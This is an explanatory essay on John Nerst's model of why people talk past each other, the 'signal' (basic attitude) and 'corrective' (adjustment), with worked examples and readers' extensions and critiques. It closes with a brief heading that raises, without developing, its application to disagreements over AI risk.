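# John Nerst's "The Signal and the Corrective" and why people talk past each other

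## What the essay says: a basic attitude and its adjustment

*The Signal and the Corrective* is an essay by John Nerst, a Swedish data scientist and blogger, about why people talk past each other. Nerst proposes that most people's opinion on a large subject has two parts: a basic attitude, the "signal", and an adjustment for cases the attitude fits badly, the "corrective". Two people can hold roughly the same two beliefs but differ over which one is basic. Each then tends to hear the other as denying what matters most. The essay probably dates from around 2017, since Nerst complains about a 140-character limit on messages, which Twitter had until November of that year.

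Nerst publishes on his own blog, Everything Studies. In a June 2021 interview for Narratives Podcast's *Erisology with John Nerst*, he said he had been blogging for more than five years. He said the blog's name reflected his interest in almost everything, especially in how topics, academic fields and kinds of knowledge compare with one another. By then, disagreement had become the blog's main theme.

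Nerst calls the study of disagreement "erisology", after Eris, the Greek goddess of discord. He uses "disagreement" broadly, to cover any difference in people's beliefs, tastes or reactions, but erisology is mostly about disagreements that go wrong. An unsuccessful disagreement, in the definition quoted in Jesse Singal's *The New Science of How to Argue* (2019), is an exchange that leaves people understanding each other no better than before, because they have mostly talked past each other or traded insults. In the worst exchanges people push each other further apart, which Nerst finds disturbingly common.

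Erisology is not an academic discipline, but Nerst thinks it should draw on more than a dozen existing ones, from philosophy and anthropology to post-structuralist theory. He told Singal that he had so far contributed 70 blog posts, totaling 170,000 words. Wolters Kluwer's *We're all erisologists and humanomicists now!*, a post on the legal publisher's blog, borrows the term and describes Nerst as someone interested in the declining health of public discourse. Nobody yet knows whether the ideas make people argue better. Nerst said he would like to see whether training people to spot the common pitfalls would help, and Singal commented that only experiments could tell. *The Signal and the Corrective* is a piece of theory. It reports no data, and Nerst supports it with examples that readers can check against their own arguments.

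### Narratives

The essay starts with narratives, which Nerst describes as simplified accounts that people build from a great many facts, most of which never come up in any given argument. A narrative covers what is happening, what matters, who the heroes and villains are, and who owes what to whom. People have to generalize to make one, because there are too many facts to list, and they have to judge some of those facts good and others bad.

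Nerst thinks the contradictions that often appear between two narratives about the same subject are usually not real. The narratives simplify the subject differently and contain opposite value judgments, but generalizations and value judgments aren't "strictly facts about the world". The more abstract and value-laden two narratives are, the more they can conflict without either being wrong.

Suppose a company opens a factory in a poor town. It hires 400 people, local wages go up, the river gets dirtier, and most of the profit goes to shareholders abroad. Two residents may accept all of these facts and still disagree about whether the factory saved the town or plundered it. Measuring the river again will probably not settle their disagreement, because they already accept the measurements but give them different weights. If one of them believed that the factory had hired only 40 people, that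 would be an ordinary mistake, which Nerst's argument does not excuse.

Nerst's claim is too strong as a statement about all generalizations. A wage survey, for example, could show that "Most factories in this region pay above the local average" is false. Many philosophers also think that moral judgments are true or false like any others. But Nerst needs only the weaker claim that people can agree on the particulars and still sum them up in opposite ways, which holds whether or not moral judgments can be true or false.

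Such differences are hard to argue away for a practical reason, which a LessWrong commenter responding to excerpts from the essay illustrated with the question of whether markets are generally good. Anyone can think of dozens of companies that behaved badly and of many places where competition works well. To settle the question, two people would have to go through hundreds of facts and then weigh them all together, and the commenter thought this last step was highly subjective.

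### Signal, noise and corrective

Nerst takes the word "signal" from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. The signal is the message someone wants to receive, and noise is whatever interferes with it. Nerst uses this contrast to describe how it feels to believe a narrative, as if one had stripped away the irrelevant detail and kept the underlying principle. But the discarded detail contains other signals, which other people may consider "stronger, truer and more important".

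Radio gives a fair picture of the difficulty. Someone listening to a concert hears the football commentary that breaks in from a neighboring station as noise, and a football fan tuned to the other station has the same complaint about the concert. An engineer can calculate a signal-to-noise ratio for either of them, but only after learning which program that listener wants. In an argument about politics the two sides have never agreed on the program. (This "signal" is unrelated to signaling as economists use the word, where people do something costly to show off a quality such as wealth or commitment.)

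A person's main signal is their basic attitude to a subject. The corrective accounts for the ways this attitude doesn't perfectly match reality, without replacing the attitude.

A corrective is much weaker than a rejection, though the two can sound identical. A teacher who says schools test children too much may think testing is good but has gone a little far, while a colleague who uses the same words may want to abolish exams. Nerst would like people to begin an argument by laying out their background assumptions, including whether they want to adjust the opposing view or reject it completely.

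Nerst illustrates this with a zebra. Everybody agrees on what the animal looks like, but some people think of it as a white horse with black stripes and others as a black horse with white stripes. The choice doesn't matter now, but Nerst remarks that it could if the fundamental color of zebras became a political issue.

The zebra is an example of what psychologists call figure and ground. We see one part of an image as the object and the rest as background, and in some drawings the two can switch, so that a vase turns into two faces. The example is useful because it removes every other source of disagreement. The two observers see the same stripes and could draw the same accurate zebra. Telling the first observer that the animal has a lot of black on it gives them no new information, and they may well wonder why anyone would mention it.

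### Two views of capitalism

Nerst's main example, which has higher stakes, compares two people's political opinions. The first person thinks the free market is extremely powerful and works best as a rule, but that there are a few outliers where it doesn't and some people will get hurt, so society should have a safety net to contain the bad side effects. The second thinks capitalism is morally corrupt and rewards selfishness and greed, and that an economy run by the people for the people is a moral imperative. But central planning seems to do badly in practice, so this person puts up with the market for the sake of prosperity.

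The first person's signal is that markets work. The corrective is that there are exceptions and victims, for whom this person supports a safety net. The second person's signal is that capitalism is wrong, but this person concedes that the alternative has performed badly and accepts markets as a necessity.

Nerst says that these two "may well come down quite close to each other" in the policies they support. Both can vote for a market economy with taxes, unemployment insurance and rules against dumping waste in rivers. If the legislature takes up a bill to extend benefits for laid-off workers, the first may back it because it deals with a side effect of a good system, and the second because it makes a bad system less harmful.

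In an invented example, 0 is a fully planned economy and 10 is a completely unregulated market. The first person's signal is 9 and their corrective subtracts 3, which gives a working position of 6. The second person's signal is 1 and their corrective adds 4, which gives 5. They are one point apart on policy but eight points apart on principle. Nerst says that talk about specific issues understates the difference between such people because it compares their signals with the correctives included, while talk about general principles overstates it because it compares only the signals.

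Even if the two people vote the same way, they still differ, and the difference should show up when circumstances change. If a new industry appears and nobody knows yet how well competition will work in it, the first person will probably want to leave it to the market until someone shows that the market fails, while the second will want public control until someone shows that only the market can do the job. They would also react differently if the reason for the corrective went away. If planned economies started to deliver prosperity, the second person would no longer see a use for markets, but the first would need a lot of persuading. If markets stopped hurting anyone, the first would give up the safety net without regret, but the second would still object to a system that rewards greed. Asking about such cases is a rough way to find out which of someone's beliefs is the signal, which a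 list of their policy preferences might not reveal.

The two views of capitalism are not exact reversals of each other, as the two descriptions of the zebra are. The first person's signal is mainly about what works, while the second's is mainly about what is right. The first person also concedes only "a few outliers", which is far from the admission the second most wants to hear, that the system is morally corrupt. So the two hold the same beliefs in reverse order only roughly, and some of their disagreement would remain even if each fully understood how the other's view was put together. The asymmetry still fits Nerst's point about narratives rather well, since a person can believe both that "markets make countries rich" and that "markets reward greed".

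### Other subjects

The same pattern appears in how people weigh science against experience. One person thinks controlled studies are the way to find things out, but adds that studies deal in averages and that a nurse with thirty years on the ward notices things no study has measured. Another thinks people learn how the world works by living and working in it, and that researchers often study jobs they have never done. This person adds that memories and habits can be wrong, so it is sensible to look at the studies too. Both will take a drug that did well in trials and stop if it makes them ill, but they will probably react differently when a new study contradicts something everyone in the trade believes.

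One citizen may see government mainly as public service and treat pork (money that politicians steer to their own districts and supporters) as an abuse that auditors have to keep in check. A neighbor may see government mainly as a way of handing out money to the well connected, while granting that somebody has to build the roads. Both want stronger auditors, the first to protect government and the second to restrain it.

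Attitudes to medicine can divide in a similar way. Some patients see doctors as healers who sometimes overtreat. Others see medicine as interference with bodies that mostly mend by themselves, but make an exception for antibiotics and emergency surgery. Both groups accept an ambulance, and either might ask for a second opinion before a back operation. They are more likely to disagree about a new screening test with little evidence behind it.

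The dispute over nature and nurture may be the closest match to the zebra. Suppose researchers find that genetic differences account for half of the variation in some trait within a population. Two readers can both understand this number correctly and still draw different conclusions from it. One concludes that the trait is largely genetic, though upbringing matters too, while the other concludes that upbringing and circumstance shape it, though genes matter too.

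### One person, both parts

In all of these cases, the same person holds both the signal and the corrective. Nerst assumes that most people have somewhat moderate views and can see some truth in each of two apparently opposed narratives. His model describes how those moderate views are put together, rather than dividing people into a mainstream that holds the signal and critics who supply the corrective.

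In *Erisology*, a post introducing Nerst's ideas to readers of the Dissensus forum, the moderator sus describes discourse as a series of rhetorical moves, as in chess, rather than a set of positions held in a vacuum. This is compatible with Nerst's model. Someone who defends markets in a room full of socialists and talks about their victims in a room full of bankers may be making two different moves from the same pair of beliefs. For Nerst, the audience doesn't change the speaker's signal, but it strongly affects whether the speaker voices the signal or the corrective.

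## How the two parts produce a failed argument

Whether people mention their correctives depends on the topic as well as the audience. They tend to leave them out when they discuss general principles and bring them back when they have to settle a specific issue.

### The arithmetic of talking past each other

Nerst uses no numbers, but a second invented example can show how much depends on the size of the correctives. Anna and Ben's company is deciding how many days a week its staff may work from home. Let −10 stand for five days in the office and +10 for five days at home. Anna thinks people do their best work at home, so her signal is +8. But she knows that new employees learn a lot by sitting next to experienced ones, so her corrective is −5. Ben thinks a company needs its people in one building, so his signal is −8. But he knows that some of his colleagues spend three hours a day on trains,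 so his corrective is +6.

This puts Anna at +3 and Ben at −2. They are 16 points apart on principle but only 5 apart in practice, because their correctives together close the other 11. Anna would allow a little over three days a week at home and Ben would allow two, a difference a manager could probably settle in ten minutes. If they spent that time arguing about whether offices are a good idea, each might conclude that the other was a fanatic.

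Correctives don't always close so much of the gap. Suppose Ben decides that a long commute is the commuter's own problem, so his corrective shrinks from +6 to +1. His position is now −7, which means less than one day a week at home, and the practical gap doubles to 10 points. He and Anna have a real dispute about policy, which they can't resolve by understanding each other better.

| Case | Anna | Ben | Apart on principle | Apart in practice |
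|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have large correctives | +8 − 5 = +3 | −8 + 6 = −2 | 16 | 5 |
| Ben's corrective shrinks | +8 − 5 = +3 | −8 + 1 = −7 | 16 | 10 |
| The correctives cancel the signals | +8 − 8 = 0 | −8 + 8 = 0 | 16 | 0 |

The distance on principle is 16 in every row, so someone who overheard Anna and Ben arguing about offices in general couldn't tell which row they were in.

In the last row, Anna and Ben would sign the same policy, but under Nerst's model they still disagree. A survey that asked only about the policy would miss this. Anna regards the office days as a concession to the need for training, while Ben regards the home days as a concession to commuters. When a project runs late, Ben will suspect the home days and Anna will suspect the meetings. In a passage excerpted in the LessWrong post *the signal and the corrective*, Nerst warns that moderate views can hide fundamental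 differences between people who seem to agree, so Anna and Ben might work together for years before discovering theirs.

Someone who cares only about the policy could object that the practical disagreement is the real one, so discussing specifics doesn't understate it. That seems right for a single vote on one rule, but not for people who have to keep making rules together as circumstances change.

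### How the conversation goes wrong

Suppose a colleague says that offices are obsolete. Anna agrees and says that people in offices mostly interrupt each other. She doesn't mention that new employees benefit from being in an office, because nobody has asked about them. Ben thinks she wants to close the office, so he replies that people working from home do their laundry, without mentioning the drawbacks of commuting by train.

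Anna now has some evidence that Ben wants everyone at a desk five days a week, so she brings up the commuters. Ben doesn't see why this should refute him, since the commuters are his own reason for allowing days at home. He replies that new employees need company, which Anna already believed. Each hears a point they already accept as an attack on what they care about most, because the person making it seems to reject that concern altogether.

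Both people went wrong by leaving things out and then treating what the other person left out as something that person didn't believe. Neither lied or misjudged a fact.

### When people fall back on the signal

Abstract topics are only one reason for leaving out the corrective. Nerst thinks people also do it whenever something makes subtlety difficult. Some of the conditions he lists concern the medium or the setting:

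- a short message, such as one with a 140-character limit
- only a few minutes to type, perhaps during a break at work
- little or no context
- a noisy discussion

Others concern the speaker's state of mind and relation to the listener:

- stress, or no time to think
- heated emotions
- a listener the speaker doesn't know or doesn't much care about
- a feeling of being under attack
- an audience in front of which the speaker can't afford to look weak
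- a sense that the opponent is about to lose

Nerst writes that in such conditions people "push in a direction rather than trying to hit a target". Anna's target is about three days a week at home, but under pressure she only argues for more. Ben is usually under the same pressure, so he argues for fewer. They move in opposite directions when they most need their correctives.

Several of these conditions also make it harder for the listener to fill in the missing part. Anna's husband has heard her worry about new employees many times, so he can supply the corrective when she complains about the office. A stranger who reads one short message from her has no other evidence of what she thinks.

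Nerst also thinks that many online arguments lack the consequences that would make people try to reach an agreement. Neighbors who quarrel about a fence still have to live next to each other, but strangers who quarrel online usually don't need to cooperate and would often rather win than agree.

The list comes from Nerst's own observation of how people argue, and it seems broadly right, though there are exceptions. A politician facing a hostile audience may add qualifications instead of dropping them, and someone who feels attacked may concede too much just to end the conversation.

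### Why people switch sides

The model also explains a habit that can look like hypocrisy. In a passage that sus quotes on the Dissensus forum, Nerst says that "you switch sides based on who you're talking to", and that this often happens to him. With someone who has the opposite signal, he promotes his own signal and ignores his corrective, even though it matches the other person's view. With someone who shares his signal, he may start arguing for the corrective. When everyone shares his signal and nobody ever mentions a corrective, he is occasionally tempted to defend something he doesn't support at all, but he usually resists because people would take it the wrong way.

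Anna would do much the same. She praises working from home when she talks to Ben, but with a friend who wants to sell the building, she talks about the trainees who have nobody to ask. After a conference where every speaker has made fun of offices, she may feel like saying something kind about the open-plan floor she hates.

Anna argues in opposite directions partly because she wants to end up in the same place each time. Her opinion stays at +3, so she pushes upward against someone at −2 and downward against someone at +10. The LessWrong post *discursive games discursive warfare* treats discourse as a kind of game or war to explain why people who agree on most specifics take opposed positions, but Anna can reverse her arguments without planning anything.

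Nerst also thinks that most people, unless they are in a very good mood, make sure their favorite narratives are safe before they give any room to others. A friend who shares Anna's signal doesn't threaten it, so she can talk freely with that friend about its exceptions. Nerst notices that he, too, reacts differently to a criticism depending on whether the critic shares his basic values.

Trouble starts when the same people hear both conversations. If Ben learns that Anna has been defending office days to her friend, he may conclude that she was arguing with him in bad faith. On a public website, everyone can read what she wrote to everyone else, so she can no longer tell different listeners different halves of what she thinks.

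### Guesses about what everyone believes

Speakers also decide what to leave out by guessing what their listeners already take for granted. A surgeon who tells a conference that doctors operate too often probably assumes that everyone in the room believes in surgery, so she offers the corrective and leaves the signal unspoken. Suppose one listener has spent the past year arguing with a brother who refuses all treatment. He thinks people need to be convinced that medicine works, and he may hear the surgeon helping the wrong side. The two may agree about every operation but differ about what "everyone" believes, and because neither has stated their guess, neither can correct the other's.

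In *48*, a Narratives Podcast interview with Will Jarvis (2021), Nerst described a related habit of listeners. He had long wondered whether people misrepresent their opponents on purpose, and came to think that they do it neither on purpose nor quite by accident. In his view, most statements are more ambiguous than they seem, especially abstract and loaded ones, and people unconsciously choose the meaning that helps their own side. If they dislike the speaker, they choose an unreasonable meaning and then believe that they disagree because the speaker is unreasonable. Nerst credits *The Elephant in the Brain*, Robin Hanson and Kevin Simler's book about hidden motives, with persuading him that the unconscious mind can do such complicated work.

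He also passed on a reader's comparison with chess. Beginners have to think about which moves the rules allow, but experts don't notice the bad ones. Similarly, a practiced arguer may notice only the interpretations that suit his own side.

Because of this, the surgeon does more damage by leaving her signal unstated. A listener who already feels threatened will tend to hear "doctors operate too often" as a rejection of surgery, and won't notice that they chose that interpretation. Nerst told Jarvis that people mostly assume others are just like themselves. When someone reacts unexpectedly, they conclude that the person is lying or simply wrong, and don't consider that the person may have different background beliefs.

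### Two conversations

In 2019, Nerst and Julia Galef discussed the model and two real cases in episode 229 of her podcast *Rationally Speaking*. The episode's description presents the model as explaining why disagreement persists "even when people agree on the key facts".

Galef's case was an exchange with Russ Roberts, an economist and the host of the podcast EconTalk, over surveying people about having children. Two sensible people could end up on opposite sides of such a question. One might think that parents' answers are useful evidence for anyone deciding whether to have a child, although people misremember and like to justify their own choices. The other might think that no questionnaire can capture what being a parent is like, although the answers could contain a useful warning. Both would read the survey without basing the decision on it alone. But if they argued about whether surveys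 can guide a person's life, it could easily sound as if one believed in data and the other opposed it.

In a series of talks with a gender studies student, Nerst found that they agreed on most particular facts, so any argument between them had to be mostly about what the facts added up to. Two people might both accept, for example, that women do more of the housework in most couples, and that some couples like it that way. One sees mainly social pressure with some free choice, while the other sees the reverse. Nerst's case illustrates the model well but is only weak evidence for it, because he was judging how much he and the student agreed. The student might have counted the facts differently, or thought that they disagreed on the most important ones.

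Galef asked whether people could settle such disputes by breaking a broad claim into specific ones. Nerst's model suggests that this would partly work. The claim "Surveys can help you decide whether to have children" would become smaller questions, such as how much sleep new parents lose and how many people say they regret having children. Anna and Ben could do the same with the office, and would soon learn whether they were 5 points apart or 10. That would be useful, and may be enough if they only need a policy.

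But answering specific questions doesn't change either person's signal. Two people can agree on each smaller claim and still summarize the whole list in opposite ways, as Nerst and the student could have done. They may also feel that the exercise missed the point, since sleep statistics weren't what upset them.

### Nerst's advice

Nerst thinks most people will accept that their signal needs a corrective, but not that it has no validity. He therefore advises starting with the other person's signal, by listening and acknowledging that it has at least some validity, and then offering a corrective rather than a replacement. He considers adding a corrective much easier than dislodging a signal, and thinks the corrective might lead to a deeper change of mind later. He also wishes people would lay out their background assumptions, so the last part of the advice is to say openly whether one wants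 to adjust the other person's view or reject it.

If Anna followed this advice, she might tell Ben that he is right about how much people learn from each other in an office, and that she doesn't want to close theirs. She could then ask for one more day at home for people with long commutes. Ben could agree to this without giving up anything he believes.

The advice assumes that Ben holds a moderate view with room for a corrective and resists mainly because he feels that his signal is in danger. If he thinks Anna has her facts wrong, reassurance won't help much. He also has to believe that she means what she says. By Nerst's account, people pick the reading that suits their side, so a suspicious Ben could take her acknowledgment for a trick to persuade him. Anna must also guess Ben's signal correctly. If she praises the office as a place to learn but he mainly values being able to see who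 is working, she has acknowledged something he doesn't much care about.

Sometimes the acknowledgment would be false. Someone who thinks the other side's basic attitude is wrong can't honestly present their argument as only a corrective to it. To be open, as Nerst asks, they have to admit that they want to reject the view. This will probably make the listener defensive, but the two won't have to argue about which kind of disagreement they are having.

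Nerst suggested to Jarvis that people could practice by taking a news story with an obvious villain and inventing a version in which that person is sympathetic. He also suggested treating other people a little as a good traveler treats a foreign country, expecting to misread things and taking extra care. He doubts that agreeing with such ideas is enough. People asked whether we should divide the world into "us" and "them" will say no, he said, and then do it anyway. An idea has to come to mind at the right moment, and someone typing an angry reply to a stranger during a break at work probably won't stop to ask what the stranger's signal is.

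## How readers extended and disputed the idea

Most public attention went to Nerst's proposed field of erisology or to his other ideas. A smaller group of bloggers and forum members took up the signal and the corrective, and some of them changed what the terms meant.

### Attention to the field and to the essay

The model reached a wider audience on March 18, 2019, when Julia Galef released her interview with Nerst, *Erisology, the study of disagreement*, on Rationally Speaking. The episode's summary lists the model alongside Twitter, postmodernism and "decoupling", the habit of judging a claim apart from its context. Three weeks later, Jesse Singal introduced erisology to readers of The Atlantic in *The New Science of How to Argue*. He praised decoupling as "erisology at its best" but didn't mention signals or correctives.

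Nerst told Narratives Podcast that he was uncomfortable when people began to use the term "decoupling" as a weapon against each other. He said he had added it as an afterthought to a long article about a quarrel between Sam Harris and Ezra Klein over race and the heritability of intelligence, and hadn't thought the wording through because few people read his blog then. Another term he coined, "wamb", which means roughly the opposite of a nerd, came up on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

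Philosophers and rhetoricians told Singal that other fields already studied disagreement. In *We Never Get Formal Teaching in How to Argue* (2019), a page of letters to The Atlantic, David M. Grant pointed out that rhetoric had done so for more than 2,500 years. Stephen Llano, who teaches rhetoric at St. John's University in New York, was friendlier. He thought people argue badly because they never practice losing, and he wanted more debates in which little is at stake. Singal replied that Nerst knows about the older fields and hopes to combine their insights, since each probably misses things the others have found.

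*The New Science of Arguing about Argument Theory*, an episode of the podcast re:verb about Singal's article, was harsher. It argues that Nerst "merely stumbled into" concepts that scholars have debated for centuries, such as stasis theory, an ancient method for finding the exact point at issue. In a trial for theft, the parties ask whether the accused took the thing, whether taking it counts as theft, whether there was a good excuse, and whether this court should decide. This method overlaps with Nerst's wish that people state their background assumptions. But it doesn't obviously help two people who answer all the questions alike and still disagree about which answer matters most. The complaint applies more to the idea of erisology as a new science than to Nerst's essay.

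### A signal outside the speaker

On the Dissensus forum, the moderator sus gave "signal" a different meaning. In *Erisology*, the signal is the view that a speaker thinks dominates the audience, and the corrective is the speaker's pushback against it. One of sus's examples is music criticism, where "rockists" treat rock as the standard for serious music and "poptimists" take chart pop just as seriously. Much of the poptimists' enthusiasm, sus thinks, is pushback. On this view, critics who called Lena Dunham and Phoebe Waller-Bridge geniuses were partly trying to prevent the neglect that women have often met. Their praise would then have meant something like "don't overlook these two", which is easier to defend than the literal claim.

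Nerst treats a signal as something a person keeps from one group to the next, whereas on the social reading it depends on the group. Suppose Anna, who prefers working from home, joins a company where everybody does so and makes fun of offices. Nerst would expect her to talk more about the drawbacks of working from home, such as lonely trainees, while still thinking it is best. On the social reading, she may be opposing whatever view seems to be winning, and after a year her colleagues might know her as the defender of offices.

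The 2021 LessWrong essay that treats discourse as a game or a war builds a larger theory on the social reading. Its author thinks people round their opinions up or down against the ideology they believe is winning. The essay describes a Catholic who no longer takes God literally but thinks the Church preserves endangered values, and an atheist who grants that faith has merits but considers religion one of the world's dominant follies. They hold very similar views and differ largely in how much power they think Catholicism has. Often the atheist grew up in a religious family, while the Catholic joined or returned to the Church after years among secular people.

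The essay's author uses the term "over-lean" for overstating a view to pull general opinion the right way, and compares it to haggling, where a buyer offers less than he is willing to pay. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described it as twisting the stick in the other direction. The author thinks people mostly don't notice they are doing it, because they have come to believe the exaggeration themselves.

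The office example shows why over-leaning is tempting and why it often achieves nothing. Suppose Anna and Ben's manager averages the positions they state. Anna really wants +3 and Ben wants −2, so honest answers would give +0.5. If Anna expects Ben to say −2, she can get her +3 by saying +8. If Ben expects Anna to say +3, he can get his −2 by saying −7. When both do this, the manager still ends up at +0.5, but Anna and Ben now look 15 points apart instead of 5. If each then tries to offset the other's exaggeration, Anna has to say +13 and Ben −12, both off the scale.

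Anna's +8 is also her signal. Someone who heard only that one remark couldn't tell whether she was stating her basic attitude or haggling.

Overcorrecting can also damage the cause it is meant to help. Leslie Harris, a historian of American slavery, checked some claims for the New York Times's 1619 Project. She disputed a statement that the colonists had declared independence partly to protect slavery, but the Times published it anyway. Harris considered the project a much-needed corrective to celebratory histories. She worried that critics would use the overstatement to discredit all of it, and by her account they did.

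### Correctives that outlive their targets

A statement that pushes against a view makes the most sense to people who have encountered that view. Nerst learned this from postmodernism. He grew up reading science books by authors such as Richard Dawkins and Steven Pinker, and he thought of postmodernists as relativists who believed nothing was true. The phrase "the social construction of reality" seemed like nonsense to him.

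Then he looked up the 1966 book by Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann that the phrase comes from. It is about roles, customs and institutions, and has little to do with the physical universe. Read this way, the claim is true but sounds trite. Nerst thinks calling it trite is unfair, because its supporters were answering people who believed that biology, geography or technology directly determines what a society is like. One of his teachers said that the academic study of science and technology had also begun as a reaction against a belief, in this case that scientific knowledge develops independently of politics. Nerst considered that belief a caricature and repeatedly said so at the time. He was hearing a reply to a view he had never been taught. His experience fits the social reading at least as well as his own model.

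Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, had the same trouble from the opposite side. He had spent years showing that scientific facts are less certain than they look, when he thought the public trusted science too much. Later he saw people use similar arguments to cast doubt on climate research. He worried that critics like him were "one war late", and compared them to generals who train recruits to fight an enemy that has moved elsewhere, but he didn't conclude that he had been wrong.

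A longer chain of reactions comes from popular music. Another member of the Dissensus forum said that the rock critics of the late 1960s were combative because they had to prove that music for teenagers could be serious art. In doing so they became obsessed with authenticity, which is part of what poptimists later attacked. The user sus replied that such efforts get attention at first but backfire when people notice that the music doesn't live up to the claims.

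Ideas also tend to get simpler and stronger as people pass them on. The anthropologist Franz Boas observed that certain Eskimo languages have unrelated words for falling snow and snow on the ground. Popular retellings inflated the number of words until skeptics mocked the whole idea, although later researchers found some support for Boas's original claim. Someone who has seen only the inflated version will write a corrective to a claim the original author never made.

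### Earlier versions of the idea

Before Nerst's essay, the economist Tyler Cowen had described "mood affiliation", in which people choose a mood, such as optimism, and then collect opinions that match it. This is close to Nerst's signal, but Cowen calls it a fallacy, while Nerst thinks everyone needs a simplification of this kind.

The blogger Scott Alexander had written about "bravery debates", in which each side sees itself as a brave minority facing a powerful orthodoxy. This anticipates the social reading, since the two sides guess differently about who is winning. In *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments* (2014), Alexander discussed a trick that works only while the subject of an argument is unclear. An atheist denies that God exists, and a believer answers that the word only refers to how beautiful and orderly the universe is. This helps to defend belief in a supernatural creator,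 even though the answer doesn't claim that one exists. The vagueness helps one side in Alexander's example but usually hurts both sides in Nerst's.

Nerst's own contribution seems to be the reversed pair. Neither mood affiliation nor bravery debates explains why someone's best argument is so often something the opponent already believes.

### Distortion as a badge

Benjamin Hoffman, a blogger who replied to the LessWrong essay, offers a less charitable explanation. He thinks groups need distorted claims to mark who belongs, since anyone might believe an accurate claim simply because it's accurate. Hoffman compares the distortions to the phantom towns that mapmakers sometimes add to their maps so they can prove that a competitor has copied them. He also cites an old Chinese story in which an official brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Courtiers showed they were on his side by agreeing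 with him.

Hoffman also argues that fights attract attention, and that a dispute looks more important when the two sides exaggerate their differences. Someone who wants to keep the dispute going can pick the opponents with the worst blind spots and argue for exactly what they can't admit. Hoffman thinks this mostly hurts spectators who mistake the performance for a real disagreement. In *Varieties Of Argumentative Experience* (2018), Alexander had made the related claim that people would always rather argue about who has broken the group's norms than about when fetuses gain brain function.

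As evidence, Hoffman contrasts Karl Marx with David Ricardo, the economist whose framework Marx used. Marx's *Communist Manifesto* defined a faction, while Ricardo only explained how economies work. People on the left and the right accept much of what Ricardo wrote without calling themselves Ricardians. Hoffman concludes that any idea that becomes a group's identity is deliberately wrong.

That conclusion is too strong. Defending an unpopular belief requires some sacrifice even if the belief is true, so a true belief can also serve as a badge. A commenter raised a different problem, using LessWrong itself as the example. Most of its members would call Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, overconfident or even arrogant. The commenter thought that someone who wants status there does better by adopting an idiosyncratic version of the site's ideas than by committing even more strongly to Yudkowsky's.

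### After someone clears up the misunderstanding

The three accounts differ most clearly in what they predict will happen if a friend shows the Catholic and the atheist that they agree on almost everything. If Nerst is right, the two should be relieved and quarrel less, though they will still differ over a new question, such as whether the city should fund a church school. On the social reading, they should start to argue about how powerful the Church is. That is partly a factual question, so figures on attendance or political influence might change their minds. If Hoffman is right, they won't welcome the friend's help, and at least one of them will find something else to fight about, especially if there is an audience.

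Emily Thorson, a political scientist at Syracuse University, gave Singal a reason to side with Hoffman. She thinks most people who argue on Twitter want to affirm their identity, often by demeaning someone who has a different one, rather than to understand each other, so the conversations work as the participants intend. Samara Klar, a political scientist at the University of Arizona, cited contrary research, which found that people expect to dislike debating politics with the other side but often enjoy it when experimenters get them to do it.

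Thorson was giving her opinion of online arguments, while Klar's evidence comes from people who probably had no followers to impress. Both could be right. If so, Hoffman's explanation would fit public arguments better, and Nerst's would fit private ones better.

In 2021, Nerst argued that people misrepresent their opponents somewhere between deliberately and by accident. He compared the conscious mind to a ruler with a "sleazy advisor", who supplies flattering propaganda and does the dirty work so that the ruler can feel honest. One of his examples was the phrase "war on Christmas", which people interpret differently depending on whether they want it to be true. If he is right, clearing up one misunderstanding may help only for a while, because the motive that produced it remains.

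### When one side is right

A popular cartoon shows two people at opposite ends of a numeral painted on the ground. One sees a 6 and the other a 9, and the usual moral is that both are right from where they stand. The usual objection is that whoever painted the numeral meant one or the other, so the two people should look for more numbers nearby or ask. The same objection could be made to Nerst's zebra example. Biologists generally describe zebras as dark animals with white stripes, because the white hair grows where the skin cells don't supply pigment.

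Nerst's model applies only to questions like which color to care about, which biology can't answer even though it can explain how the stripes form. One person can still be more right than the other. But Ben has to know what Anna is claiming before he can show that she is wrong, and the model is meant to help him find out.

Still, people could easily misuse the idea by passing off a mistake as a difference in emphasis. Why the colonists declared independence is a question for historians. Harris thought, roughly, that the 1619 Project could be a useful corrective overall and still contain a false sentence about it.

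### The pull toward the middle

Nerst assumes that most people hold fairly moderate views, and the two people in his main example end up with similar views. The LessWrong essay goes further and says that when intelligent people are on both sides, both sides usually have some merit. A reader could easily conclude that the fair position is halfway between the two.

But the midpoint depends on what people say, so trusting it rewards exaggeration. If Ben answers honestly and Anna exaggerates, the manager who splits the difference gives her exactly the +3 she wanted. The middle can also be wrong when everyone is sincere. In 1850, someone halfway between an abolitionist and a slaveholder still supported keeping many people enslaved.

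The hosts of re:verb make a political version of this objection. They think the kind of debate Nerst and Singal want requires people to "bracket" social differences and argue as if they were equals. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, whose work they cite, argued that this tends to favor those who already have the advantage. The hosts also see an authoritarian agenda behind the rules, but there is little sign of one in Nerst's essay, which asks people to acknowledge each other's basic attitudes. Their point about bracketing has some merit, though, because someone with little to lose can easily begin with a friendly acknowledgment, while someone defending their own rights may not see why they should.

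The best reply is that Nerst describes how people combine two beliefs without judging whether the result is correct. An abolitionist may have a signal of −10 and no corrective, and be right. Nerst also allows people to reject a view completely, as long as they say so. But his advice does favor moderate positions, because it works best when both people have something to concede.

### Testing the model

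Nobody can directly observe which of a person's beliefs is the basic one. If Anna and Ben settle their dispute quickly, Nerst can say that their correctives were large, and if they don't, he can say that the correctives were small, so his explanation doesn't predict which will happen. Nerst himself told Narratives Podcast that what he writes is "always speculation", and that it scares him a little when people take it very seriously.

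Researchers could test parts of Nerst's model, however. They might ask people for their exact position on remote work, including any exceptions, then give half of them two minutes and the other half twenty to write about it for a stranger. The model implies that the hurried writers would leave out more of their exceptions, even after accounting for the shorter texts, and that their readers would guess positions more extreme than the real ones. Researchers could measure both results without having to decide what anyone's signal is.

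In one experiment with some bearing on this, psychologists asked some people to argue to win and others to argue to learn. Those who argued to win were more likely to say that the question had one objectively correct answer and that anyone who didn't accept it was wrong. This fits Nerst's claim that people drop their qualifications when they compete, but it fits the social reading about equally well. It doesn't show whether opponents hold the same beliefs in reverse order. That is the most distinctive part of the model, and no experiment seems to have tested it yet.

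## Does the model fit disagreements over AI risk?

Neither Nerst nor anyone else seems to have applied his model to AI risk, so the application that follows is untested.

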